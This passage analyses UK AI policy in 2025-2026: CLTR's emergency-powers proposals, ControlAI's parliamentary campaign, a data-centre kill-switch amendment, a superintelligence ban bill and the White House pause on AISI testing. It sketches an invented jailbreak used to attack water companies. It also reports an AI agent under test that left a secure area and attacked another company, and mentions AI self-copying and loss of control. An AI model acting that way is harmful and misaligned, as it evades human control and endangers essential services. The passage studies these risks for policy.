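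CLTR also asked for a national AI Security Strategy, like the one Britain has for biological security, to make clear who was responsible for what. It cited the Covid pandemic as a reason to prepare for unlikely but very damaging disasters.

Without a new law, ministers could have published the strategy, started the exercises with willing companies, and invited companies to report incidents voluntarily. The duty to report and the emergency powers, which were the strongest part of the package, needed an Act of Parliament, so they depended on the same bill that other advocates were still waiting for.

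### An invented attack on the water supply

Suppose that in the week CLTR published its report, a criminal group jailbreaks an American company's AI model that many British businesses use for programming. On Friday night the group uses the model to break into the computers of three water companies. By Saturday morning, treatment plants in two counties have stopped.

The AI company's security staff notice the suspicious accounts late on Friday and close them. They may choose to tell AISI, but British law does not require it, and the company's lawyers might prefer to wait. Regulations from 2018 require the water companies to report serious disruption to their regulator, but the companies have up to 72 hours to do so and may not know that the attackers used AI. So on Saturday the government may know that the water is off in two counties without knowing what connects the failures.

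CLTR's proposals would require the AI company to report what it had found. AISI would be the obvious recipient because its staff understand the models, while the National Cyber Security Centre would deal with the attack itself. Apollo Research (2025), which tests advanced models for deceptive behaviour, suggested a similar scheme in which developers would notify a government agency within 24 hours and the agency would coordinate the response across departments. In this case even a 24-hour deadline would fall after the water supply had failed, but the report would still help other water companies protect themselves.

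Officials would next want to know whether the jailbreak works on other models and whether the attackers have opened new accounts. Police can ask a court for a suspect's records, but that power is designed for investigating people and would be a poor way to find out how a model's safeguards failed. The power to demand information that CLTR proposes would let officials ask the company directly.

The company now says a proper repair will take three days. Ministers want it to switch off the model's programming features for British users until then, but the company refuses.

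Ministers' main existing option is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets them make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, and a threat to the water supply counts as an emergency. But they would have to show that the need was urgent and that existing law might not be enough, then write the regulations over a weekend and get Parliament's approval within seven days. No government had ever used these powers, even during the pandemic, when ministers relied on public health law and a new Act instead. Using them would be even harder to justify on the Friday night, when the only evidence was of a jailbreak and some suspicious accounts.

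So Shaffer Shane's image of disconnected levers is slightly too strong here. Ministers would have a power they could use, but it is slow and nobody has tested it on an AI company. A power written for AI emergencies, which officials had already practised using, would let ministers act faster.

A British order is hard to enforce against a company with no staff or property in the UK. Restricting British users' access would do little to stop attackers abroad, so ministers would need the company to disable the feature everywhere. If the attackers were running an open model on their own computers, its developer could not see the attack or switch the model off. A restriction would also affect hospitals and businesses that use the model for legitimate work, so somebody would have to decide on exemptions.

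CLTR's four objectives end with the response. The water companies and local authorities would handle most of the recovery under the usual emergency arrangements, but ministers would still have to decide when to restore the programming features for British users. AISI could test the repair, but it does not certify systems as safe, and a minister might be reluctant to lift the restriction without that assurance. Apollo Research's scheme includes a later phase for strengthening defences against future threats, which might include checking whether the same jailbreak worked on other companies' models. CLTR's system would need a similar phase, because otherwise the same group could return a month later using another company's model.

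### Comparison with the 2023 paper

CLTR was writing about resilience before the government's priorities changed. Its 2023 paper with the Turing Institute's security researchers had "resilience" in the title. In it, Janjeva and colleagues divided the life of an AI system into three stages (development, first use and longer-term spread) and described 12 kinds of risk across them. They advised policymakers to act as close as possible to the point where each risk begins.

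| | Paper of August 2023 | Report of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Twelve kinds, including loss of privacy, bias, job losses, accidents, misuse and concentrated power | Sudden incidents, such as terrorism or the disruption of vital services |
| Incidents | Collect and share analysis to find patterns of harm | Make companies report serious incidents so that the government can react quickly |
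| Information from developers | Regular reports on new models, perhaps in a central register | Secure access to information about threats, and a power to demand more in a crisis |
| Control over development | Explore registration, licensing and legal liability | Proportionate risk management, without regulating individual models |
| Emergency powers | None | Powers to direct companies and restrict access to models |

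The two documents had different purposes, so some of the contrast is unsurprising. The first was a general guide to AI risk, and few people would expect a report on emergencies to discuss the carbon emissions from training a model. The 2023 paper also had authors from the Turing Institute, who may account for some of its attention to bias.

A paper that CLTR published alone in 2024 is a fairer comparison, because it was also about incidents. UKAuthority reported that CLTR worried that the technology department lacked information on misuse, biased models, AI failures in public services, and harm from AI companions and therapists. By September 2025 CLTR was asking companies to report serious security incidents. This narrower focus came after ministers had removed bias from AISI's remit. CLTR may have been following the government's lead, or it may have left out harms that do not need a response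 within hours.

CLTR's view of the risks seems to have changed much less than its proposals. Longterm Wiki's *AI*, a copy of CLTR's own AI page from March 2026, lists the concentration of power and threats to democracy among CLTR's concerns. CLTR was still working on "chronic and societal" risks, the regulation of frontier AI and how AI companies manage risk. An organisation that had adopted the government's narrower view of AI security would probably have dropped some of these.

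In 2023, Janjeva and colleagues wanted to catch dangerous abilities during development, before they could lead to harm that was harder to deal with. Shaffer Shane later told TIME that preparing for emergencies meant accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". CLTR had lowered its expectations of what the government would do during development.

But the Centre had also become firmer about legislation. In 2023 it had asked ministers only to "explore" licensing, and warned that this could take many years to introduce. In 2025 it asked for a legal duty to report incidents and for powers ministers could use against companies that refused to cooperate. It presented these proposals in terms of national security, to a government that had yet to introduce any binding rules for frontier AI.

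When ministers made security their priority in 2025, CLTR already had suitable contacts and vocabulary. James Ginns, its head of risk management policy, gave evidence at the first hearing of an inquiry into national resilience (transcript, Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, *UK Resilience*, 2023). The 2023 paper also said that national security officials should be strongly represented when the government dealt with AI companies' industry bodies.

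### Testing as an industry

In the 2023 paper, Janjeva and colleagues also anticipated the government's interest in growth, calling AI assurance a British strength and recommending investment in it. Matt Clifford gave similar advice in his growth plan, and ministers responded with a roadmap for the assurance industry.

The argument is that a hospital or bank is more likely to buy an AI system if someone other than the seller has checked it. The firms that do this checking also create jobs and can sell their services abroad. Ministers can therefore support safety testing as part of their plan for growth, without seeing it as a cost to the AI industry.

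This is reasonable, but a testing firm that depends on developers for its income has a motive to go easy on them. Janjeva and colleagues saw a possible need to accredit auditors, and suggested that government contracts might require thorough testing. Those measures would help raise standards and create demand for testing. But large companies pay for audits of their accounts partly because the law requires it, and without a similar duty, the AI companies with the most to hide could decline to be tested. A certificate would also have been little help in the invented attack if the criminals found their jailbreak after the auditors had finished.

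### Arguments for and against CLTR's approach

The best argument for CLTR's approach is that prevention may fail under any law. Even a strict British licensing system would not stop criminals from using a model released abroad. Officials would still need to know whom to call and what they could order a company to do.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions for different reasons. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, dealt with AI escaping human control and warned that failures of advanced models could spread across essential services. It advised developers as well as governments. Chatham House (2026), the international affairs think tank, believed that rivalry between the United States and China, among other obstacles, had made international coordination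 on AI almost impossible. It advised countries and companies to prepare for a crisis and to work out in advance how they might cooperate after one.

Working with officials also has practical advantages. An adviser they trust can help settle the many details that matter in an emergency but are too small to attract a campaign, such as who receives a warning at night. It may also learn of weaknesses that the government would not discuss in public. These benefits are difficult to measure from outside, so an adviser can easily overstate its influence and critics can easily dismiss it.

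The main objection to CLTR's approach is that it may leave developers free to build and release whatever they like until something goes wrong. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, complained that Britain had "stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI models". Most frontier companies had already promised at the Seoul summit to identify risks, test models before release and be open with governments about this. Ritchie wanted ministers to make companies keep those promises, including by requiring tests before release, and thought this would be simpler than relying on rules about how people use AI.

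CLTR included prevention among its objectives, and its proposals would have had some effect on how companies behave. A company that must report serious incidents needs staff who look for them, and one that could lose access to the British market for a week has a reason to fix its safeguards beforehand. But these pressures would be weaker and less direct than a rule requiring companies to test their models and deal with what they find.

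How much this matters depends on the kind of disaster. Engineers can usually restore a water supply, and a quick response limits the harm. If a terrorist has already used a model's advice to make and release a dangerous pathogen, cutting off access to the model comes too late. The same is true of an AI system that has copied itself to computers in other countries. For harms like these, most of the benefit comes from acting before a model is released, the stage at which Shaffer Shane expected the government to do least.

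It also depends on whether stronger rules were politically possible. If they were not, CLTR gave up very little by asking for emergency powers. If ministers were still undecided, CLTR, as an expert body, may have made it easier for them to avoid regulating developers when it spoke of accepting more dangerous models. It was also conceding something Labour had promised in its manifesto. On the other hand, the Trump administration was hostile to rules on individual models, and a power that ministers would use only in a crisis was less likely to provoke it.

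A minister with emergency powers to cut off a widely used AI model could misuse them, for example to stop people from finding embarrassing information during a political crisis. Any law granting such powers would need to define an emergency clearly, set a time limit and let companies challenge an order. An amendment that the Labour MP Alex Sobel later proposed to a cyber security bill would have created a blunter power to shut down whole data centres.

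The government was slow to treat AI as a source of sudden emergencies. On 3 February 2026, CLTR published advice on how ministers could govern the risk of loss of control. Three weeks later, an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious threats to the country, would include such scenarios. According to Parallel Parliament, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2025 edition already mentioned AI as a "chronic" risk. The government uses that word for long-term challenges rather than sudden events that need an emergency response. He did not say whether the next edition would be different.

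By October, the government was announcing its own measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A month later, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* found that most of the country's emergency plans were out of date because they dealt with one crisis at a time. The invented attack would test that weakness, since a minister who switched off the model to protect the water supply might also disrupt hospitals that used it. The committee also counted dozens of resilience committees, strategies and plans, most of them unconnected to one another, and the AI Security Strategy CLTR wanted could easily become another.

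## ControlAI's campaign among members of Parliament

While CLTR advised officials on handling an AI emergency, ControlAI asked politicians to call publicly for a law. By 5 May 2026, 125 members of Parliament and the devolved legislatures had signed its campaign statement. In September one of them, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence, but the government refused to back it.

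### What the politicians signed

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three short paragraphs. The first notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". The Center for AI Safety published their warning in 2023. A politician who signs is saying only that these people gave the warning, so a cautious MP could sign without deciding whether AI might kill everyone.

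The second paragraph is the closest to the government's own language. In it, ControlAI first says that "specialised" AIs, such as those used in science and medicine, "boost growth, innovation, and public services", which would have fitted easily into Matt Clifford's growth plan. It then says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". National security was the government's other priority, but ministers had not gone this far. Peter Kyle told the Munich conference that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, which, unlike ControlAI's claim, leaves open the possibility that people could build it and keep control.

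The demand comes in the last paragraph, which says the UK can have AI's benefits and limit its risks by "delivering on its promise" of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Ministers had not delivered that regulation, but the wording is almost the same as in Labour's 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy.

The statement's three paragraphs do not quite fit together. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT are neither specialised nor superintelligent, yet they are the systems Labour had promised to regulate. "Binding regulation" could mean anything from Kyle's modest plan to make voluntary testing compulsory to an outright ban. ControlAI wants a ban and asks the public to demand one from their MPs, but the statement does not mention it. This made the statement easier to sign, but it also meant ministers could not tell from a signature what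 the politician would vote for.

ControlAI was already talking about national security before ministers renamed AISI, so the renaming was not the reason it started. TIME quoted the statement on 6 February 2025, eight days before the renaming, and 16 politicians had signed it by then. The line about growth could have been a response to the growth plan, then three weeks old, but Labour had been talking about growth since before the election.

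TIME also reported a YouGov poll that ControlAI had commissioned in January. It found that 87% of British adults supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. The first figure is close to the 89% that the Ada Lovelace Institute found later that year for a similar question, which was just as easy to agree with. The gap between 87% and 60% is more useful because it suggests that a substantial minority wanted safety checks but not a ban. ControlAI's statement asked politicians for regulation, the more popular of the two.

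### From a cold email to a signature

The most detailed account of the campaign is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started in late 2024, so its staff wrote to politicians who had probably never heard of it. If a politician agreed to meet, staff gave a briefing on the risk of extinction and asked for a signature. They then encouraged supportive politicians to do more, first by speaking out publicly and later by using their position in Parliament to ask for a debate or propose an amendment.

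ControlAI had between 9 and 15 employees during this period, about three of whom focused on British politicians. They held more than 160 meetings. Of the 125 people who had signed by May 2026, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories ranged from John McDonnell on the left of the Labour Party to the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, and included a former AI minister, Viscount Camrose.

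Of the politicians who met ControlAI and had not already supported its campaign, about 48.5% signed afterwards. That is a high rate for such an unfamiliar subject, but it would probably be lower for a typical MP. The rate covers only politicians who agreed to meet, and those who accept a meeting about extinction with an unknown organisation are likely to be more interested in AI than those who don't.

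ControlAI also gave the public a tool for writing to politicians. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails. lgonza and the co-author estimate that these led directly to between five and ten signatures, or at least a thousand emails per signature, compared with roughly two meetings per signature. The emails may also have helped indirectly, because an MP who has heard from several constituents about superintelligence has more reason to accept a briefing.

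### How the campaign compares with others

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it to be among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. They have a conflict of interest, which they disclose. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied some of the figures and had the chance to comment on a draft. The post ends by recommending ControlAI to donors.

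| Campaign | What supporters backed | Support | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5½ years |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 12 months |
| Conservative Environment Network | Broad environmental principles | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years |
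| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Open letters against net zero policies | About 50 politicians | About 3 years |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | A pledge for councillors | 1,152 councillors | About 2 months |
| Greenpeace | A pledge to vote on climate | 223,737 voters | About 12 months |
| Results UK | Membership of parliamentary groups | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years |
| Friends of the Earth | A motion calling for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3½ years |

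ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, twice the rate of Zero Hour, the campaign most like it, but much of that lead comes from counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Among MPs alone, ControlAI gained about 46 in 16 months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour gained MPs at about the same rate and kept that up for much longer. The People's Pledge gained 87 in one year.

The authors also say that ControlAI won over about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, compared with the 6.8% of councillors who signed the Palestine pledge. The 8.9% figure looks like a mistake. It assumes a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, which is roughly the membership of the two Houses at Westminster, but 32 of the 125 signatories sat outside Westminster. The correct figure is nearer 7%, about the same as for the councillors.

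The campaigns also asked for very different commitments, and Greenpeace did not count politicians at all. The 412 MPs who supported Friends of the Earth signed an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that takes seconds to sign and rarely leads to a debate. Joining a parliamentary group commits a member to even less. lgonza and the co-author classify ControlAI's request as demanding, equal to Zero Hour's, because the signatory takes a public position on a new and strange-sounding subject. But Zero Hour's supporters endorsed a particular bill whose contents opponents could attack, while ControlAI's endorsed a law that nobody had yet described.

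ControlAI had fewer advantages than most of the other campaigns. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and a poll had already found that 61% of the public wanted a referendum. By the time Zero Hour started, Parliament had passed a climate law and adopted a net zero target. Very few politicians anywhere had taken a public position on extinction from AI when ControlAI sent its first emails. About three people persuaded 46 MPs in those circumstances, which is impressive even if it is not a record.

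Signatures are only useful if they help to change the law, and Friends of the Earth was much more successful at that than ControlAI. Its campaign began in May 2005, the government announced a climate bill 18 months later, and the bill became law in 2008. After a similar length of time, ControlAI had the support of 125 politicians but no government bill.

#### Meetings with ministers

Official records show that ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies or others in favour of the technology from October 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. At the technology department, industry representatives outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than all the non-industry groups combined.

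These figures show whom ministers met, but they are a poor measure of ControlAI's disadvantage. ControlAI mainly lobbied backbench MPs and peers, whose meetings do not have to be published, so the records leave out most of its work. They also omit any conversations companies had with backbenchers or special advisers. The 530 meetings involved more than 50 organisations, while ControlAI's figure covers only one. A company may also meet a minister about a data centre or a government contract without discussing safety law. The nine-to-one ratio is a better comparison because it includes other groups outside industry, but it does not show how many of them wanted stricter rules.

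### PauseAI UK's protests

On 30 June 2025, about 60 PauseAI UK supporters staged a mock trial, with a judge and jury, outside Google DeepMind's London office. They accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at the Seoul summit by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without publishing details of its safety testing.

A protest by sixty people is not evidence of widespread public anger, but the protesters named a company, a model and a broken promise, all of which journalists could check. ControlAI's statement accuses nobody in particular, which probably makes it easier for politicians from different parties to sign but gives reporters less to investigate.

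PauseAI sought support in Parliament as well as protesting. In August, TIME reported that 60 parliamentarians had signed the group's open letter making the same accusation against Google. Two of them, Baroness Kidron and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, also supported ControlAI's statement. On 10 December, an MP opening a debate on the risks of AI thanked two PauseAI members for helping to prepare for it, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

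### The appeal of December 2025 and two debates in the Lords

On 8 December 2025, Booth (2025) reported in The Guardian that more than 100 parliamentarians who supported ControlAI were calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. They worried that ministers were acting too slowly under pressure from technology companies.

Sobel made the case to his own party that month in the LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). He quoted the manifesto and blamed "competing priorities" for the delay, politely implying that the government had broken its word. He accepted that the country needed growth but said it needed "the right kind of growth", which AI could not safely provide without regulation of the most advanced systems. He wrote that regulation should steer companies away from building uncontrollable superintelligence. This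 demand was clearer than the one in the statement, though he still presented it as a way of keeping Labour's promise.

In January the campaign reached the House of Lords. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative supporter, opened a debate on 8 January and asked ministers to protect the country from risks "including extinction". Parallel Parliament (2026) records his fear that there might be only five years left to act. Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, thanked ControlAI for its support and asked what the government was doing to bring about an international moratorium on superintelligence.

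Of the ten peers who spoke before the minister in Lord Hunt's debate, five supported an international moratorium or ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Four of those five were on ControlAI's list of supporters. The other five peers thought a moratorium or ban impossible, unwise or both, and none of them was on the list. ControlAI had helped to put the subject on the agenda, but the debate does not show that it had persuaded the House.

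Supporters of a moratorium relied on precedents. Hunt mentioned the nuclear treaties of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has ratified. He also described Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility treatment, which proposed a 14-day limit on research with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. Hunt argued that Britain had settled a moral question before the technology forced it to, and that its researchers later benefited from clear rules.

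Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham, also a Conservative, argued that nuclear weapons had spread even though they need enriched uranium and huge facilities. Superintelligence would be easier to hide, he said, and whoever built it first might dominate everyone else. He did not want the West to stop while North Korea carried on.

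Markham's comparison is weaker than it sounds, at least for now. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which other governments can look for. He was also arguing against a one-sided moratorium, while Hunt had asked for an international one. His objection applies better to the bill Sobel introduced in September, because it would bind Britain before any other country had agreed to stop.

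Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, had not signed ControlAI's statement. He rejected the moratorium ControlAI really wanted, telling the House that he had talked to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute and believed it would be unenforceable. But he asked the government to consult on regulating the next generation of general-purpose models, and to consider giving AISI legal powers to make companies submit them for testing. These requests were very close to what Labour had promised and to what ControlAI's statement demanded.

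The minister, Baroness Lloyd, repeated the government's usual answer about existing regulators and would not speculate about a law. Five days later, another minister, Lord Leong, said the government would legislate "where necessary" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

### The shutdown amendment

On 18 March 2026 Sobel and 11 other MPs proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services from hackers. ControlAI had advised on the wording. Eight of the 11 co-sponsors appear on its list of supporters, but the list is undated, so it does not show whether they signed it before or after sponsoring the amendment. They came from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, and one was an independent.

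UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have let ministers give themselves the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one. Newspapers and ControlAI called it a "kill switch". Ministers would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had helped to cause this, and that the result might be large-scale disruption, serious damage to national security or many deaths.

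The sponsors included several safeguards against misuse. A minister who used the power would have had to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. If officials had to enforce the order themselves, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel it or award compensation. Data centres would have needed equipment to shut down on command and a secure line to the government. They would also have had to take part in regular exercises, much as CLTR had recommended for AI companies.

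Sobel argued for the amendment in the government's terms. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes him as saying that uncontrolled superintelligence could do as much harm as a nuclear strike, and that Britain was not ready for it. He had also written an article for ControlAI titled "Britain is not sovereign without an AI kill switch".

Yet the power might not have covered the emergency that ControlAI fears most. It would apply only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to companies providing essential services. A model that escaped while its developer was still testing it would probably not qualify. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that an agent it was testing had left a secure area and attacked another AI company. British ministers could do little about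 a data centre in America, but the power might not have covered a similar accident in a British one either.

ControlAI also said the amendment could be the first law to define superintelligence, which overstates what it does. The relevant passage lists subjects for a report that ministers would have to publish every six months, including systems "described as" superintelligent. The power to shut down data centres did not depend on that passage.

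The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June along with many others. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Sobel telling MPs that having data centres in Britain allowed the government to regulate them. But MPs did not vote on his proposal. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists three amendments that went to a vote, on digital sovereignty, hostile states and sharing information with foreign authorities. All three lost. MPs also did not vote on a more modest proposal to give AISI, within 72 hours, technical details of cyber incidents involving AI.

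The bill passed without the shutdown power and moved to the Lords, where peers could propose it again. Computer Weekly had reported that the government did not endorse the idea. Ministers may have thought it unnecessary because the bill already allowed them to give directions in the interests of national security. The minister also told MPs that the bill took a "technology-agnostic approach" (Hansard, 2026). A special power for AI would not have fitted that approach well.

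### A bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel announced in July that he would go further. Writing for PoliticsHome, he said a superintelligent AI would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon a country could use, and would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else. If he is right, Markham has little reason to worry about losing the race, because there is nothing to gain by winning. But if a government could keep control of such a system, stopping alone would leave Britain at the mercy of whoever continued. Much of the argument about a ban therefore depends on whether a superintelligent AI can be controlled, a technical question that researchers have not settled.

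He introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to propose a new law. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft it was based on, defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly developed it could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Ministers would monitor large suppliers of computing power. Developers would have to take precautions against improving a model's ability to hack computers, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology. The draft would also ban substantially automating AI research and require ministers to work towards an international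 agreement.

The bill's rules on research and dangerous skills would affect companies well before anyone built a superintelligence. Hacking is one such skill, and a model that is better at finding weaknesses in software can help an attacker break in or help a hospital repair its systems first. Under the draft, good intentions are no defence for deliberately developing superintelligence or helping others to do so, and work designed to improve these skills counts as help. The bans would apply to the government too, so ministers could not exempt a military project.

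A ban punishable by life imprisonment was much more than the campaign statement had asked for. On the page carrying the statement, ControlAI offered MPs a "surgical" bill to regulate frontier AI, a description that is hard to apply to such a ban. ControlAI said it had already presented the bill to Downing Street.

Sobel still used language that the government might find appealing. In his speech, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, he praised what AI could do for medicine and prosperity, and warned of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He also told MPs that "we need to take back control", borrowing the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. Baroness Berger, a leading supporter in the Lords, had told Ahmed that success would mean official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat as well as serious investment in British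 AI, which ministers already supported.

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a treaty. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. Several had already signed ControlAI's statement. The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the statement, because its signatories endorsed a bill whose title made its purpose clear. It had fewer names than the 93 that ControlAI had collected at Westminster by May, which may mean that some earlier signatories wanted regulation but not a ban, or that politicians had less time to sign the letter.

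The bill still had little chance of becoming law. Parliament set its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, for Friday 13 November, and no report of a debate or vote that day has come to light. The Commons usually considers backbenchers' bills on Fridays, when many MPs are in their constituencies. Opponents can talk until time runs out unless at least 100 MPs vote to end the debate, and in May ControlAI had the support of fewer than 50. The day before Sobel's speech, MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) pointed out that backbenchers often introduce such bills to draw attention to a subject.

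The government could have found time for the bill if it had wanted to. It said a ban was not the right approach, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

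## The interruption of AISI's early access to models in 2026 and what the government did next

The government's approach to frontier AI in 2025 depended on the goodwill of American companies and of a White House that disliked new AI rules. In September 2026 the White House asked two of those companies to keep their latest models from British testers.

### The White House request

Politico broke the story on 24 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI access to each new model until American agencies had tested it. A British official confirmed the report the next day. An unnamed American official gave the reason that "they're American companies", and said the United States had the same policy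 for every new frontier model.

The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes some sense, because whoever first gets a model that is good at finding software flaws can repair their own systems before anyone attacks them. But AISI had been testing unreleased American models since at least 2024, and the official did not explain why it now had to wait.

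Anthropic had apparently complied with the request before the story appeared. It had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to some American organisations while it worked with the US government on wider access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, thought the request also covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. If so, AISI could no longer test those three before release, even if the dispute ended quickly.

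The White House had made a request, so the companies could in principle have refused. But Anthropic had good reason to cooperate because, as Stan notes, the US government had blocked it earlier that year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

The timing was embarrassing for Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. On 22 September he met President Trump at the United Nations in New York. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same day that Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global agreement on AI. He was presenting Britain as an honest broker, but two days later it emerged that the United States did not want British officials to see its newest models first.

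### How access returned

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for the UK and attributed it to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister.

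Narayan gave Parliament his own account the next day in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). He wrote that ministers had worked with the companies and the US government for several weeks, including at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. He said the aim was to "retain" access, which made it sound as if AISI had never lost any. The only model he named as under test was Gemini 4 Argon, made by Google, which was not one of the two companies in the September reports. Butcher wrote that AISI had also regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Narayan's statement does not confirm that.

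Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report, so its gap was longer.

The White House did not publicly explain why it had reversed the decision. Narayan's lobbying may have worked, or American agencies may have finished their reviews. Official attitudes in Washington were also changing. Trump had often dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, but on 9 October his new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

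### What the dispute revealed about voluntary access

In 2026 a foreign government asked companies that had cooperated with AISI for years to stop. Critics of voluntary access had mostly worried that the companies themselves would refuse to cooperate. British officials had no legal right to access the models, because Peter Kyle's 2025 agreement with Anthropic did not bind the company and ministers had never introduced their promised law to make testing compulsory.

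That law's testing requirement would have been hard to apply to Mythos 5.1, because Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering this one only to American organisations. Companies that did want to sell a model in Britain would have had to choose between British law and a request from their own government. They would probably have followed Washington's request and delayed the British launch. AISI would still have had to wait, but British users would not have received the model before AISI could test it. That would have protected them better than the voluntary arrangement did, though it would have somewhat disadvantaged British businesses that wanted the model immediately.

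The partnership with the United States worked rather better in this episode than voluntary access did. Ministers had spent 18 months on good terms with the administration and the companies, and they resolved the problem faster than Parliament could have passed a bill. But Washington restored access as a favour in October and can withdraw it again as soon as November. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that AISI could "no longer take privileged access for granted".

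They did not ask for a law either. They wanted AISI to rely less on early access by helping British testing firms to grow, advising departments on buying from them, and researching how to verify what AI companies and their systems do. This would be useful, but private firms, like AISI, need the developer's permission to test a frontier model before release.

### The measures of 12 October

Burnham had already raised the status of AI in government. Narayan attended cabinet, and an AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance reported directly to the prime minister.

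The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan announced several measures in a speech at Imperial College London, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He compared AISI's work with that of the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state lacked the means to enforce them. The comparison is less flattering than he intended, because the factory inspectors had an Act of Parliament to enforce and could enter a mill without the owner's permission, whereas AISI had over a hundred specialists but no such power.

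The most developed measure concerned the government's own computers. In two pilot programmes, officials had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments and other public bodies, and Narayan extended the work. He had less to announce on the other three:

- **Incident response.** Officials would plan how government should respond when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, cause serious harm.
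- **The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.** Ministers were "considering" how the bill, by then in the Lords, could deal with loss of control and get organisations to report near misses.
- **Verification.** The government would explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders check developers' claims about how they had built and run their systems.

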